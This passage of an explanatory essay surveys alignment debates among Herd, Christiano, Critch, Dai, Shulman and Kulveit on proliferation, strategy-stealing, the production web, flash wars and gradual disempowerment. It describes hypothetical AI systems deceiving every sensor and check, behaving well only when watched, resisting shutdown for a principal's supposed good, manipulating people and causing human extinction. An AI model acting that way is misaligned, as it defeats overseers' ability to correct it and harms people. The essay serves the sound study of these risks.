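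A commenter objected that this conflicts with the end of the argument. If the first attacker wins because it can disable everyone else, then the first holder can do so too, and a pivotal act is not so difficult. If nobody can disable everyone else, then a later attacker can't secure its victory either. Herd answered that an act can succeed and still be difficult and bloody, so decent holders may put it off while weapons become more destructive, until the worst holder acts instead. This answer makes the argument consistent, but only by assuming that the holders who could act first are more scrupulous than one who comes later.

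Herd expects AI to spread if nobody stops it, but says little about how fast. Slow spread is possible. Only nine states hold nuclear weapons, as he acknowledges, and the world has survived their standoff so far. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favour of having more than one holder, describes intermediate arrangements in which a few governments run national projects, or companies and public-interest groups share them. The essay concedes that wide access could give many people the means to threaten civilisation with biotechnology or cyberattacks. Keeping the number of holders small also gets harder as AI needs less computation. At the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given capability would fall 243-fold in five years.

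The number of holders matters more if any one of them could cause a disaster. Suppose one could, and each holder has a 0.1% chance per year of launching a successful attack, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such attack within 50 years is then 39% with ten holders and more than 99% with a hundred. These figures are only an illustration, but they show why Herd worries about proliferation even if nearly every holder is sensible.

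Many of Herd's critics deny that one attacker is enough. One accepted that attackers have the advantage in biotechnology but doubted that they have it everywhere. Another argued that having more holders strengthens deterrence, because an attacker has to face all the others. In response to a similar suggestion, Herd said that physics makes it much easier to blow things up than to build things that resist explosions. Deterrence also requires the victims to know who attacked them, and a clever attacker could set two rivals against each other. Herd thought a world with a hundred holders would be too unstable to last more than a few years.

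Herd also cites Eli Tyre, who reached a similar conclusion by asking which forms of conflict would make a pivotal act necessary. Tyre argues that one would be necessary if the decisive weapons favour either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and if someone can develop and deploy them cheaply or quietly. He considers both conditions likely because aggressors will look for forms of conflict that meet them. Nobody can test this claim yet, because the weapons do not exist.

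The objection most relevant to intent alignment is that every holder would have superhuman advice. An AI trying to do what its principal wants should warn them if a winner-takes-all contest is likely to end in disaster, and point out any cooperative plan that would serve them better. Such advice could prevent many of the wars that begin with a miscalculation. It would do less to restrain a holder who understands the odds and wants the whole future badly enough to take the risk. Herd noted that a ruler who cares mainly about the very long run might consider the destruction of the present world a small sacrifice. A holder also can't be sure its rivals have received the same advice or will follow it.

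After two days of discussion, Herd revised his second step. He now thought the danger was so obvious that the first holders probably would attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one. He still believed that a handful of systems controlled by different governments could coexist for a while, though not indefinitely, and he thought none of the commenters' solutions were workable.

Herd's remaining hope was that the first people to talk with a superhuman AI would declare a global moratorium on developing more. They would promise to share the benefits widely so that other governments would accept the moratorium, and use their AI to enforce it with as little force as possible. They would then have the obedient AI work out how to build an AI with good values of its own, and put that one in charge. In Dai's terms, Herd's position had moved from the Corrigible Contender to a Pivotal Tool followed by a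 Sovereign Singleton. In *Seth Herd's Shortform*, he later drafted advice to the White House science office, hoping that governments would recognise what such AI means for national security and slow its spread, perhaps in cooperation with China.

Solving intent alignment does not provide everything Herd's plan requires. If the moratorium is voluntary, governments must coordinate, and if it is not, the winner of the race must be trustworthy.

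### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano (2019) takes a more hopeful view of competition between AI systems in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He supposes that people control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls the other 1%, and asks whether people can expect to keep 99% of the influence over the long-run future. The AI seems to have an advantage because its goals are already settled and it can plan for those alone, while people need time to find out what they want.

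The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of "flexible influence". Flexible influence is influence they can later use for whatever they decide is worthwhile. For example, an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips might start by making money, and an aligned AI can make money in the same way for its principal.

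The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a winning strategy. An extra mark never harms the player who has it, so if such a strategy existed, the first player could make any opening move and then follow it. Both players would then win, which is impossible. The argument does not require the first player to watch the opponent and copy moves. Likewise, Christiano imagines aligned AI finding good strategies by the same methods as unaligned AI, not by spying on it.

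Christiano takes the argument for the 99% figure from Jessica Taylor. In it, people are divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI. If total influence is fixed and every group can play as well as the AI, then by symmetry each of the 100 players can expect 1% of the total, so people keep 99%.

The same reasoning applies to ten equally powerful principals, one of whom is ruthless. If each has an aligned AI as good as the others', each can expect to keep a tenth of the influence. Intent alignment makes this possible, because a powerful AI with its own goals would gain influence for itself instead of for its principal. If the assumption holds, the Corrigible Contender can compete without a lead, as Dai's table requires.

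But Taylor's argument assumes that rivals divide a fixed total, and rivals can also destroy part of what they are fighting over. Lukas Finnveden noted in comments on Christiano's post that real conflicts have no such fixed total. Shah agreed that people who had solved alignment and held 99% of resources would probably keep at least that share, provided that they were not fighting among themselves. Much of what Dai and Herd fear is that kind of fighting.

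A peaceful principal's AI may be just as able to devise a surprise attack as the AI of Herd's attacker, but the principal can use that strategy only by striking first. If it waits, it may have nothing left to respond with. So even if the assumption is true of what each side's AI can do, a peaceful principal may still lose because it won't strike first.

Christiano treats the assumption as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail. He considers the most important to be a failure to align AI, a problem that researchers have solved in this hypothetical case. Nearly all the others concern reflection or coordination.

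Several problems arise because people need time, safety and a sound mind to decide what they want. An opponent that does not depend on living people can threaten to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems people rely on. If an AI's aim is "whatever Paul wants", an opponent can interfere with it by changing what Paul wants. Some values are also easier to argue for than others, whatever their merits. People care about things besides future influence, including their own lives and comfort, so they may not be willing to do everything a single-minded competitor would.

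Values also change between generations. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had no obvious way to secure them. Christiano worries about generational change roughly ten times less than about other kinds of value drift, because later generations may well be wiser than his own. He is less comfortable with changes that genetic engineering might produce.

Coordination can fail when a party uses its willingness to destroy something valuable as a threat in bargaining, because nobody can be confident how the bargaining will end. Reckless parties can also gain. Finnveden argues that a small group has less reason than a large one to contribute to public goods such as avoiding extinction, yet benefits from them equally. Groups with simple goals may also find it easier to work together than groups with complicated ones.

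Institutions can have the same bias. If it is easier to build an effective organisation around some values than others, those values gain an advantage, and society might end up pursuing whatever resembles its short-term measures of success. Christiano considers this a real problem but a smaller one than AI alignment, because companies and bureaucracies are still weak compared with the people who make them up.

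The assumption holds only if people also deal with most of these problems, so it cannot show that intent alignment is sufficient. Dai thought researchers were really treating strategy-stealing as a goal, and that this made sense only if flexible influence would get people most of what they want and the goal was not too hard to reach. Otherwise, he suggested, researchers might do better to help governments coordinate against unaligned AI, or to seek a decisive lead over it.

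Dai's main objection was that a corrigible AI may not be able to compete. He compared the problem to playing chess against a superhuman opponent. He would know that his opponent was gaining better positions, but he could stop this only by letting an AI that played to win choose every move. Similarly, a principal who insists on judging which resources are worth having may lose to an AI that plans for itself.

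Christiano replied that the principal does not have to choose the moves. He had in mind an instruction more like "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it" than "start a car company". If rivals are gathering something the principal has never thought of, a competent AI would realise the principal would want it too. Dai suspected him of using a narrow idea of the principal's preferences when arguing that such AI is safe, and a broad one when arguing that it can compete. Christiano explained that he meant what the principal would prefer on reflection, and that the narrower designs in his earlier writing were steps in training, not finished systems.

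Dai answered that this reading would still let an AI resist shutdown for its principal's supposed good. Christiano accepted that people may want to enforce corrigibility in all cases, as a safeguard against such errors. But if the safeguard makes an AI less effective, it trades capability for safety, which a Contender can't do, according to Dai's table.

### Two rivals and a year of reflection

Christiano expects groups with different preferences to reach efficient outcomes eventually, because under an inefficient outcome, there is some change every group would prefer. Dai replied that this amounts to assuming coordination is easy, at least in the long run. An example with invented numbers shows how two parties can fail to make a change they would both prefer.

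Alice and Bob lead rival powers, and each holds half of all influence. Each can spend the next year reflecting on what to do with that influence, or spend it competing for more. If only one of them competes, that leader ends up with 80% and the other with 20%. Influence is worth less to a leader who has not reflected, so a leader's payoff is their full share of influence if they reflect, but only 70% of that share if they compete. In each cell, Alice's payoff comes first.

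| | Bob reflects | Bob competes |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice reflects** | 50, 50 | 20, 56 |
| **Alice competes** | 56, 20 | 35, 35 |

If Bob reflects, Alice gets 56 by competing and 50 by reflecting. If Bob competes, she gets 35 by competing and 20 by reflecting. She therefore competes whatever he does, and Bob reasons the same way. They end up with 35 each, although each would have had 50 if both had reflected. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither leader is malicious or mistaken.

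The result depends on how much reflection is worth. If influence without reflection had only 60% of its full value, a leader who competed while the other reflected would get 48, less than the 50 from reflecting together. Each leader would then prefer to reflect as long as the other did, so they would need to trust each other but would have no reason to cheat. Leaders who underestimate the value of reflection may therefore believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma when they aren't, so a lack of wisdom can make coordination harder.

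Aligned AI lets either leader reflect while their AI competes for them, which Christiano describes as decoupling deliberation from competition. If the strategy-stealing assumption holds, Alice's AI keeps her half of the influence against Bob's AI, and she loses nothing by taking a year to think. Competing in person no longer makes sense, so she must choose between pausing completely, with her AI idle too, and delegating the competition to it.

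| | Bob pauses completely | Bob delegates to his AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice pauses completely** | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| **Alice delegates to her AI** | 80, 20 | 50, 50 |

Both leaders delegate, and both get 50 without having to agree on anything. In this case intent alignment achieves what would otherwise have required coordination, and Christiano's hopes for it are justified.

However, the table leaves out any damage from the competition itself. Suppose that when both Alice and Bob delegate to their AI systems, sabotage, spending on weapons and the risk of war destroy 40% of what they are competing for, leaving each with 30. Alice still prefers to delegate, because she would get 20 if she alone paused and 80 if Bob alone paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma again, and each gets less than the 35 they would have received by competing in person without such damage.

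Aligned AI also makes it more tempting to break an agreement to pause. In the original table, a leader who cheated gained 6 points, scoring 56 instead of 50. If AI competes on the leader's behalf, the gain is 30, because cheating no longer means giving up the year of reflection. An agreement would hold only if leaders expected to lose more than 30 points for cheating.

AI might help impose such a penalty. It could inspect data centres, detect violations and suggest terms that human negotiators would miss. Rivals could even jointly build an AI that puts enforcing their treaty above any later order from either of them, as the United States and China do in the AI 2027 scenario. But an AI loyal to Alice will help her evade inspections if she wants it to. It also can't make Bob accept a treaty, so the leaders still have to decide to limit themselves.

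Delegation also cannot entirely separate reflection from competition. Christiano acknowledges that Alice and Bob will want to learn from each other while they think, which gives each a chance to manipulate the other. He adds that their bargaining position may change before they finish thinking. At the start, neither knows whose AI will do better, so both have reason to promise that the winner will treat the loser with respect, but the winner loses that reason once the outcome is clear. Christiano is less worried about this than about manipulation, but he has no settled answer to it. The simplest remedy is for Alice and Bob to make at least a minimal agreement before their AI systems start competing.

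## Whether aligned systems could still lose control together

Alice and Bob each know who their rival is, so they can at least try to make an agreement. A modern economy has millions of participants, and no two of them could settle its direction between themselves. In 2021 Andrew Critch argued that competition in such an economy could take control away from people and eventually kill them, even if no person or AI system intended it. If obedient AI systems could take part in this process, intent alignment would be insufficient even in a world without anyone like Herd's attacker. Paul Christiano replied that the systems in Critch's main example were not aligned, and the two argued about it at length in the comments on Critch's post.

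### The production web

Critch described several disasters in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A "multipolar" world has several powerful parties instead of one. His main example begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing software companies turn it into a management assistant, which studies a company's cash flows, workflows and internal communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find it can do nearly all of their work, including settling disputes among staff. Companies that rely heavily on it make decisions faster and the others fall behind, so the software spreads through almost every industry and replaces even some chief executives.

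The most automated companies negotiate fastest and begin to trade mainly with each other. Companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities deal with new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form what Critch calls the production web, a network that can operate without input from outside companies. One member develops an engineering assistant that can improve the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous payments.

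People benefit at first, because goods and services become plentiful and very cheap. But the companies find ordinary banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Legal cases against the companies are hard to bring, because the test in antitrust law is whether consumers are worse off, and they appear to be doing well. By the time people agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, and humanity dies out.

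Critch then retells the story with different details, but humanity dies out in every version. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand regular reports on how the companies spend their money and how this will benefit society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. In a much faster version, automated trading organisations have made deals with almost every major company by day 150 and begin covering the Earth with factories early in the second year.

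### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch uses the different versions to illustrate what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP. Such a process is robust because it tends to continue when someone interferes with one participant, and agent-agnostic because the outcome depends little on which participant carries out which step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Whoever is in front chooses the route, but the person in front may change along the way.

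Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, explained that roles such as producer and consumer account for these processes better than the choices of particular firms do. One would predict the result by asking whether the market has monopolies or unions, and whether the industry influences its regulators.

In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Critch describes this pressure as a control loop, which corrects departures from a course as a thermostat corrects changes in temperature. If one company keeps its human managers, its competitors take its customers, and automation continues without it. Another of his examples is the race to the bottom on safety standards, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled. Such processes can also be beneficial. Critch supports proposals for companies to compete at regulating AI well, because that competition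 could sustain itself in the same way while protecting society.

One remedy is to ensure that every participant strongly prefers not to marginalise people or drive them extinct. Another is to reduce competitive pressure and give companies better ways to cooperate. Critch considers both valuable and arguably necessary. He notes that persuading a whole group to skip a restaurant is sometimes easier than persuading one person to leave the group. Similarly, aligning or shutting down one company's AI may be harder and less effective than changing the conditions under which all the companies compete.

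The strength of the control loop depends on how efficient markets are. One reader considered the post among the most important on AI risk but thought Critch had assumed too much efficiency. Large companies can survive for a long time without adopting the best methods, and customers may turn against a company that automates too aggressively. These frictions would slow the process and give people more time to respond, but they might not stop it.

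### Whether the shareholders would notice

Vanessa Kosoy saw the production web as an ordinary alignment failure, since the management assistants end up working against the goals of the people who own them. Christiano agreed and asked how this could happen if the assistants were aligned. He argued that an aligned company would also automate, join the trading network and produce as efficiently as possible. Competition can force everyone to produce and invest, but it does not determine what they do with the proceeds. He asked Critch at what point an aligned company would use its resources against its shareholders' interests.

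He also asked why an aligned chief executive would not tell the board what was happening. The disaster is bad for the machines' principals, so machines acting for them should seek human help to prevent it. If food and oxygen became scarce, aligned systems should work as hard to secure them as they had worked to build factories.

Christiano considered two explanations. One was that aligned executives had handed over to unaligned ones, which would be an alignment failure. The other was that the executives wanted to benefit people but would lose to their competitors if they did. About the second, he asked what prevented the executives from gathering resources just as fast as their competitors while still letting shareholders decide how to use them. This is the strategy-stealing assumption applied to companies.

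Critch answered with a more detailed account of how a board loses control. At first the automated executive meets the board regularly and adjusts its plans to the board's wishes. The board then notices that the meetings make the company slower than its competitors, and tells the executive to hold fewer. The executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting meetings, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on. Critch considers the executive highly aligned because it is following the board's instructions.

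He also preferred to think of alignment as a quantity that research can increase, and objected to treating it as something a system either has or lacks. He warned against rounding a number close to 1 up to 1. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives almost zero, while 1 stays at 1. If a system makes a decision its principal would reject once in 10,000 times, the probability of at least one such decision in 10,000 independent decisions is about 63%. This matters most when a single bad decision can do permanent damage, because an AI that is trying to help its principal would correct many of its other mistakes once it noticed them.

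Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but he thought Critch's executive had very little of it. Central examples of what alignment research tries to prevent include a system that keeps its principal satisfied day to day while moving further and further from what the principal wants, and a system that behaves well only when someone can check.

Christiano has the stronger argument here if we use his definition of alignment. A board that asks for fewer meetings still wants to make a profit and wants its members to stay alive, and an AI that is trying to do what the board wants would take that into account. But Critch's account does not require a bad motive. An aligned executive could warn the board honestly and still have only bad options to offer, because a more cautious company would shrink and a less careful one would take its place. The disaster would then be a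 failure of coordination, and an unusually severe one, since the boards would have to fail to agree on anything even as the danger became obvious and each board received clear warnings from its own AI.

Another reader asked why the executives wouldn't arrange the agreement themselves, since each could approach competitors with a proposal and many of those competitors would be looking for one too. Kosoy similarly argued that if the first aligned systems are bad at cooperating, their principals can ask them to design systems that cooperate better, and have a reason to do so if they think their rivals may do the same. This would work only if the systems learned to cooperate before making threats or commitments they could not withdraw.

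Someone else pointed out that maximising share price is different from benefiting shareholders. A company can raise its share price by polluting the air its shareholders breathe, or by ruining another company whose shares they also own. If a board tells an AI to maximise the share price, an aligned AI should ask whether the shareholders want that. An AI that follows the instruction without asking could contribute to something like the production web without deceiving anyone.

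### What it costs to keep people in control

Critch thought that organisations that aim only to acquire more resources tend to defeat those that also care about something else, such as good relationships between parents and children. Christiano agreed that this could happen but thought it would be very slow. He imagined an economy in which the average participant saves 99% of its resources while he saves only 95%. He estimated that his share of the world's wealth would roughly halve by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

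A simple calculation gives a similar result. Growing 10,000-fold takes about 13.3 doublings. If everyone saves once per doubling and earns the same return, each doubling multiplies his share by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. After 13.3 doublings he has 58% of his original share, but he is about 5,800 times richer than when he started and could easily pay for food, clean air and a comfortable life.

Christiano therefore thought that caring about people is only a slight competitive disadvantage, unless the alignment tax is large. He thought people were more likely to lose out through war between groups that save at different rates, or through the seizure of property. Critch agreed that supporting people takes few resources in the long run, but he thought that in the early years small advantages could accumulate before anyone responded to them.

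To explain how, he described two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A subculture in one of them cares only about efficiency, and its AI does what the subculture wants. The subculture makes its culture more productive, so the other culture tolerates a similar group to keep up. Each change is too small to make the leaders negotiate. Members of both cultures invest in these groups or copy them, since that is the easiest way to gain influence, until the groups control both cultures.

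Christiano asked why the efficient groups would win, since people who care about human welfare can also invest to have more influence later. Dai had suggested that groups with uniform values coordinate more easily, and Critch thought this was an important part of his argument. Critch expected the parts of each culture that run production to cooperate well, because they negotiate quickly and have simple aims.

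Christiano tested this with the example of widget makers in the United States and China. He saw no reason for them to cooperate better than the two countries do. An American company that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would make less money, and competition would select against it. Critch replied that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained from it. This shows that such companies can make deals, but not that they would make better deals than the people they work for. Christiano asked for a concrete example of that, but Critch had not given one when he said he would try to address the confusion in another post.

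By then Critch and Christiano agreed on more than their first comments had suggested. Critch wrote that the problem was a failure to cooperate on alignment, and that solving it would take skill at both cooperation and alignment. Christiano thought they broadly agreed on this. They still disagreed about how much harm competition would do and what companies would do if left alone. Critch expected large technology companies to make their systems reliable enough to serve each owner's interests, but not reliable enough to preserve humanity when many such systems compete. Christiano feared that companies would fail even to serve their owners' interests, because customers and boards may be quite happy with a misaligned system that passes every audit.

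### Governments with honest advisers

Carl Shulman, who helped create the race model, thought that good intent alignment would prevent the production web because governments would step in. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion a year at the time, and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of about $130 trillion. Their share of the AI industry was larger still. These powers regulate companies and even invade small countries over far less than human extinction. If their AI advisers didn't lie, their leaders would learn that they were about to die along with everyone else. Only a handful of governments would need to agree, and they were rich enough to give up some growth and still stay ahead of other countries. Shulman allowed that this could change if AI let small companies or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop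 them.

Critch estimated a 10% or greater chance that, this century, two or more cultures would lose control over AI by competing with each other, until humanity died out. He gave at most about 3% to a takeover by a single system or group. In an interview on AXRP later that year, Christiano guessed that the possibility of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. His figure is an expected loss of value rather than a probability, so it can't be compared directly with Critch's. All three figures are personal judgements, but they help explain why each man worked on the problem he did.

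Shulman's reply is less convincing for disasters that happen quickly. Critch also described a "flash war", in which two countries build AI to monitor each other's weapons and threaten total retaliation if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions and everyone dies. In one version the retaliation is automatic, and in another people launch it because the system misinformed them. Better detection would make a false alarm less likely, but the disaster also depends on both sides choosing to deter large threats by making their own.

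One participant adapted this story to systems that were mostly intent-aligned. In this version, leaders hand over military decisions because they wrongly believe their AI is very good at them. The AI misjudges the risk and sincerely advises them to make hair-trigger threats. A conflict starts and moves too fast for anyone to intervene. Shulman doubted that leaders would give such complete and irreversible control to such incompetent systems, and he thought AI powerful enough to run a war should be able to forecast one. The participant answered that leaders may see AI perform well in many other areas and assume it will also make good military decisions.

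The adapted flash war is a better example of aligned systems causing a catastrophe together than the production web is. Nobody in it has bad motives, and a system can be mistaken about a rival's intentions and still be aligned in Christiano's sense. The time available for correction also matters a great deal. Shareholders in the production web have years to notice that something is wrong, while leaders in a flash war may have minutes.

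### Christiano's contrasting story

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), published shortly after Critch's story, also describes a world full of automated companies and governments that cannot tell what is going on. But Christiano said that every machine in his story is misaligned, and that none is trying to help people and failing because of how the machines interact. "Outer" alignment concerns whether the training objective is the right one. The machines in this story learn aims that follow naturally from their training objectives, which reward them for making the world look good by human measurements.

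People in the story respond sensibly when small things go wrong. They build better ways to measure what AI systems do, so that training can reward good actions and the systems find it harder to deceive anyone. This works for a while. But AI does more and more of the world's work, and eventually it can deceive every sensor and check. People then can't tell a good world from one that only looks good, and they end up dead or without power.

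In Christiano's story, alignment is somewhat harder, society more competent and the result worse than he expected. He put it at around the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations on each count. He thought people would more likely have a long time, measured by how much thinking they and their machines could do, and would make much more progress.

Shah summarised both stories in the Alignment Newsletter and found them very similar. He thought Critch presented the disaster mainly as a failure of coordination and Christiano mainly as a failure of intent alignment, but that each story is plausible only because both failures are present. He therefore saw the main difference as where to intervene, and on balance he favoured technical work on alignment. Critch agreed that removing either failure would make the stories much less plausible.

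A reader of both stories suggested that the disagreement depends partly on how hard it is to keep an AI system on course. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, Critch's boards are abandoning an easy task under competitive pressure, and better institutions could make them keep doing it. If each correction takes a large part of the original training effort, the system was badly misaligned to begin with. Christiano's story suggests that corrections could become harder as systems become more capable, until no amount of vigilance is enough.

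### When institutions no longer need people

Christiano's main objection to the production web was that its shareholders had no reason to put up with it. But most people own few shares, and companies could serve their owners faithfully while everyone else lost influence. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued more broadly that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through small improvements in AI, without any breakthrough or hostile system.

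People influence these institutions partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and deciding what to buy, and partly because the institutions cannot work without them. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken both kinds of influence as it replaces human labour and thought.

Companies need workers and pay them wages. Workers spend those wages, so companies have a reason to produce what workers want. If AI does the same work for less, a smaller share of total income goes to workers and a larger share to the owners of machines. Companies then produce what those owners want and what other automated companies need. Most people could still buy things, but their choices would have less influence on what the economy produces.

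Culture depends on people too, because they create ideas and decide which to pass on. A belief that badly harms the people who hold it will often lose followers. If AI writes, recommends and discusses much of what people read and watch, ideas can spread because they suit AI systems or the companies that run them, whether or not they benefit people.

A government needs citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff its offices. Even a ruler who faces no elections has to worry about strikes, mutiny and a shrinking tax base. A government that gets its revenue from automated companies and its security from AI has less reason to worry about these. Citizens may keep the right to vote, but they would have little power to defend it.

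Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of control in one area to cause losses in others. Wealth can buy political influence and shape public opinion, and changes in law and culture can speed up automation. Their work extends earlier research that considered AI's effects on one area at a time. They call for further research, international coordination, regulation and major changes to society.

Aligning each AI to its own principal may not prevent this loss of influence. A company's AI cuts costs because the owner asked it to, an official's AI makes the tax office cheaper to run, and a reader's AI finds enjoyable articles. Each does what its principal wants, but none is supposed to preserve the bargaining power of workers or citizens. They had that power because they were needed, whether or not any principal intended it. A company that kept its workers to preserve their influence would bear the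 whole cost and barely change the overall result, which makes this a coordination problem of the kind Critch described.

Two arguments from 2021 can serve as replies. Shulman argued that people with honest AI advisers will see a disaster coming. Voters could then act while they still have power, for example by taxing automated companies and giving everyone a share in them. Christiano's calculation about savings suggests that people who own capital can remain wealthy without working, even if they consume more of it than others do. Both replies are strong if property rights are secure and ownership is widespread. They are weaker for people who own nothing or whose government can already ignore them. And because the decline is gradual, the warning may never be urgent enough for a majority to act on it.

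### Replies and possible tests

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) broke the danger down into a chain of causes that risk managers could study. In its model, more capable AI comes into widespread use and displaces workers, who eventually cannot afford what they need to survive. No single system or event is responsible, and small disruptions may weaken society until one critical event sets off a catastrophe. The paper concludes that much of this risk must be managed downstream, by controlling how society adopts AI and meeting people's economic needs.

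Income support could break that chain, because people who receive enough money can buy food without a job. But it would not restore the influence that concerns Kulveit and colleagues, because people who live on payments from a government that doesn't need them depend on its goodwill. A society could prevent poverty and still allow disempowerment, so the two versions of the danger call for partly different policies.

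In August 2026, a more critical reply, *Why do we need social singularity?*, examined the account by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It pointed out that such accounts depend on the assumption that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption is open to doubt because mass unemployment could cause unrest, a fall in investment or a political movement against automation, and any of these might slow AI down. The companies' delays in 2026 show that alarm can slow development, though so far only by weeks or months. An interruption might also be violent, and the gradual decline would then end in a sudden crisis instead of a recovery.

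Several of the premises can be tested before anyone builds AI powerful enough to run an economy. Critch assumes that companies drop human checks that slow them down, and Christiano assumes that keeping the checks puts companies at little disadvantage. Researchers could compare companies in the same industry that require different amounts of human approval for AI decisions, and measure the effect on speed, profits and market share. If the companies that require more approval fall only slightly behind, Critch's control loop is weak. Researchers would have to repeat the study as AI improved, because human approval takes up a larger share of the time when everything else gets faster.

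Simulated markets could test whether AI systems with different principals warn those principals of shared dangers and propose agreements. A bad result alone would not support Critch, because the systems might be misaligned. Critch asked Kosoy whether she had inferred misalignment from the outcome or from particular decisions. Researchers could use that distinction by showing each decision to the principal whose system made it, fully explaining its consequences, and asking whether the principal would have approved it. If principals endorsed every decision but rejected the overall outcome, the failure would be in coordination. The swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face is not an example of such a failure, because nobody had told the agents to attack.

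Comparing how citizens are treated in states that live mainly on oil revenue, which requires few workers, and in states that rely on income tax gives some evidence on whether governments listen to people because they need them. Norway is a difficult case for the strongest version of the argument. It has earned a great deal from oil for decades and remains a democracy that provides generously for its people. But it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, and its government still needs workers, soldiers and officials. If its earlier institutions explain why it still treats its people well, citizens elsewhere would need to secure similar protections before AI replaces most of their work.

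## Whether obedient AI can damage its principals' judgement

Most replies to Critch and to Kulveit and colleagues depend on people knowing what is good for them, so that shareholders object to their own ruin, governments act on honest warnings, and voters protect their influence while they still have some. In 2018 Wei Dai argued that AI could weaken this kind of judgement while sincerely trying to help. An obedient AI would then carry out its principal's mistaken wishes, and this could happen even if the principal had no rivals.

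### Values outside familiar situations

A program that learns to recognise animals from photographs may do well on pictures like those it learned from but badly on unusual ones. Engineers call the move to unfamiliar inputs "distributional shift". They can also search for an "adversarial example", an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the program confidently gives a wrong answer.

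Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of such weaknesses. People acquire their values in a narrow range of situations, and outside that range those values may give nearly random answers. He called the human counterparts of AI's faults "human safety problems". He had once thought of them as something like software bugs that show up in rare cases, but the comparison with machine learning made him suspect that people behave sensibly in only a small fraction of possible situations.

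A helpful AI could take its principal out of that part by giving them a great deal of power very quickly. In Dai's example of the moral questions that new powers can raise, someone playing a game on a very powerful computer discovers that it has produced a species of apparently conscious creatures. It is unclear whether the player may shut the game down, and whether it matters if the player saves it first, ever intends to restart it, or knows that identical creatures live in other copies of the game. Leaving it running may also be wrong, because it may use resources that could do far more good elsewhere. Moral instincts offer little guidance here because they formed in a world where nobody could pause or duplicate a life.

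AI could also offer people options they cannot resist. Dai was thinking of much stronger versions of addiction to video games and social media. A tired principal might ask for something enjoyable to do in the evenings, and the AI might design a game that they come to prefer to their work, friends and children. One of Dai's readers could easily imagine almost everyone spending their lives in addictive virtual reality. Even a careful search for what someone would like best could have this result. An AI that compares millions of possibilities and picks the one its principal rates highest may pick one that the principal overrates, as Goodhart's law predicts.

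Dai's third example was a moral or philosophical argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. A wealthy principal might ask what they owe to future generations, and the AI might do as asked and sincerely offer an argument that neither of them can fault. The principal might then commit a fortune to a cause they would have rejected after another year's thought.

Dai acknowledged that people would invent new addictions and dangerous technologies even without AI. But he expected AI to make the problem much worse by speeding up invention more than it speeds up understanding of how to handle inventions safely.

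Rivals can exploit the same weaknesses. Dai thought AI would learn to manipulate people more easily than it would learn to protect them. Manipulation is easier to train because success can be measured by whether the target adopts the intended belief, whereas protection requires distinguishing manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a reliable test for that. Refusing all contact with outsiders would keep manipulators away but also prevent a person from learning from anyone else. People who are sure of simple values can accept that isolation more easily than people who are uncertain and hope to improve their views.

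### Instinct and reflection

Rohin Shah thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it seemed. Adversarial examples fool image programs even though they are very close to the training data, whereas human reasoning has worked well in environments very different from those of early humans. He expected quick intuitive judgements to fail in strange situations, but thought that people reasoning explicitly might notice the strangeness and take more care. Dai agreed that people might reason their way to correct conclusions if they had enough time and friendly company, but thought that explicit reasoning is often wrong in the short run and that persuasive false arguments target it directly.

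The commenter cousin_it made nearly the opposite objection to Dai. He thought that reflection was the danger and that instinct protected against it. A person may develop a grand theory that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, and be held back only by a gut feeling that mass killing is wrong. If so, an AI that encourages its principal to reflect could make the principal less safe.

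Dai replied with the example of the game, where people have no basis for a gut feeling. One reader tried to answer his questions about it with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's principle against irreversibly destroying unique knowledge and experience. Dai pointed out that this principle gives no weight to whether the creatures are happy or suffering. The exchange gives cousin_it some support, since a reasonable-sounding theory left out something most people would immediately care about.

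Dai accepted that reflection goes wrong quite often, but saw no alternative to getting better at it. He later suggested that instinct and reasoning check each other, because people feel confused when the two disagree. The check fails if both make the same mistake, or if one feels so certain that it overrides the other. He suggested that Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults could be cases of people getting past this safeguard in others, and he doubted that it would withstand the greater pressure AI could apply. Instinct has also supported plenty of cruelty towards outsiders, so trusting it alone would not be safe either.

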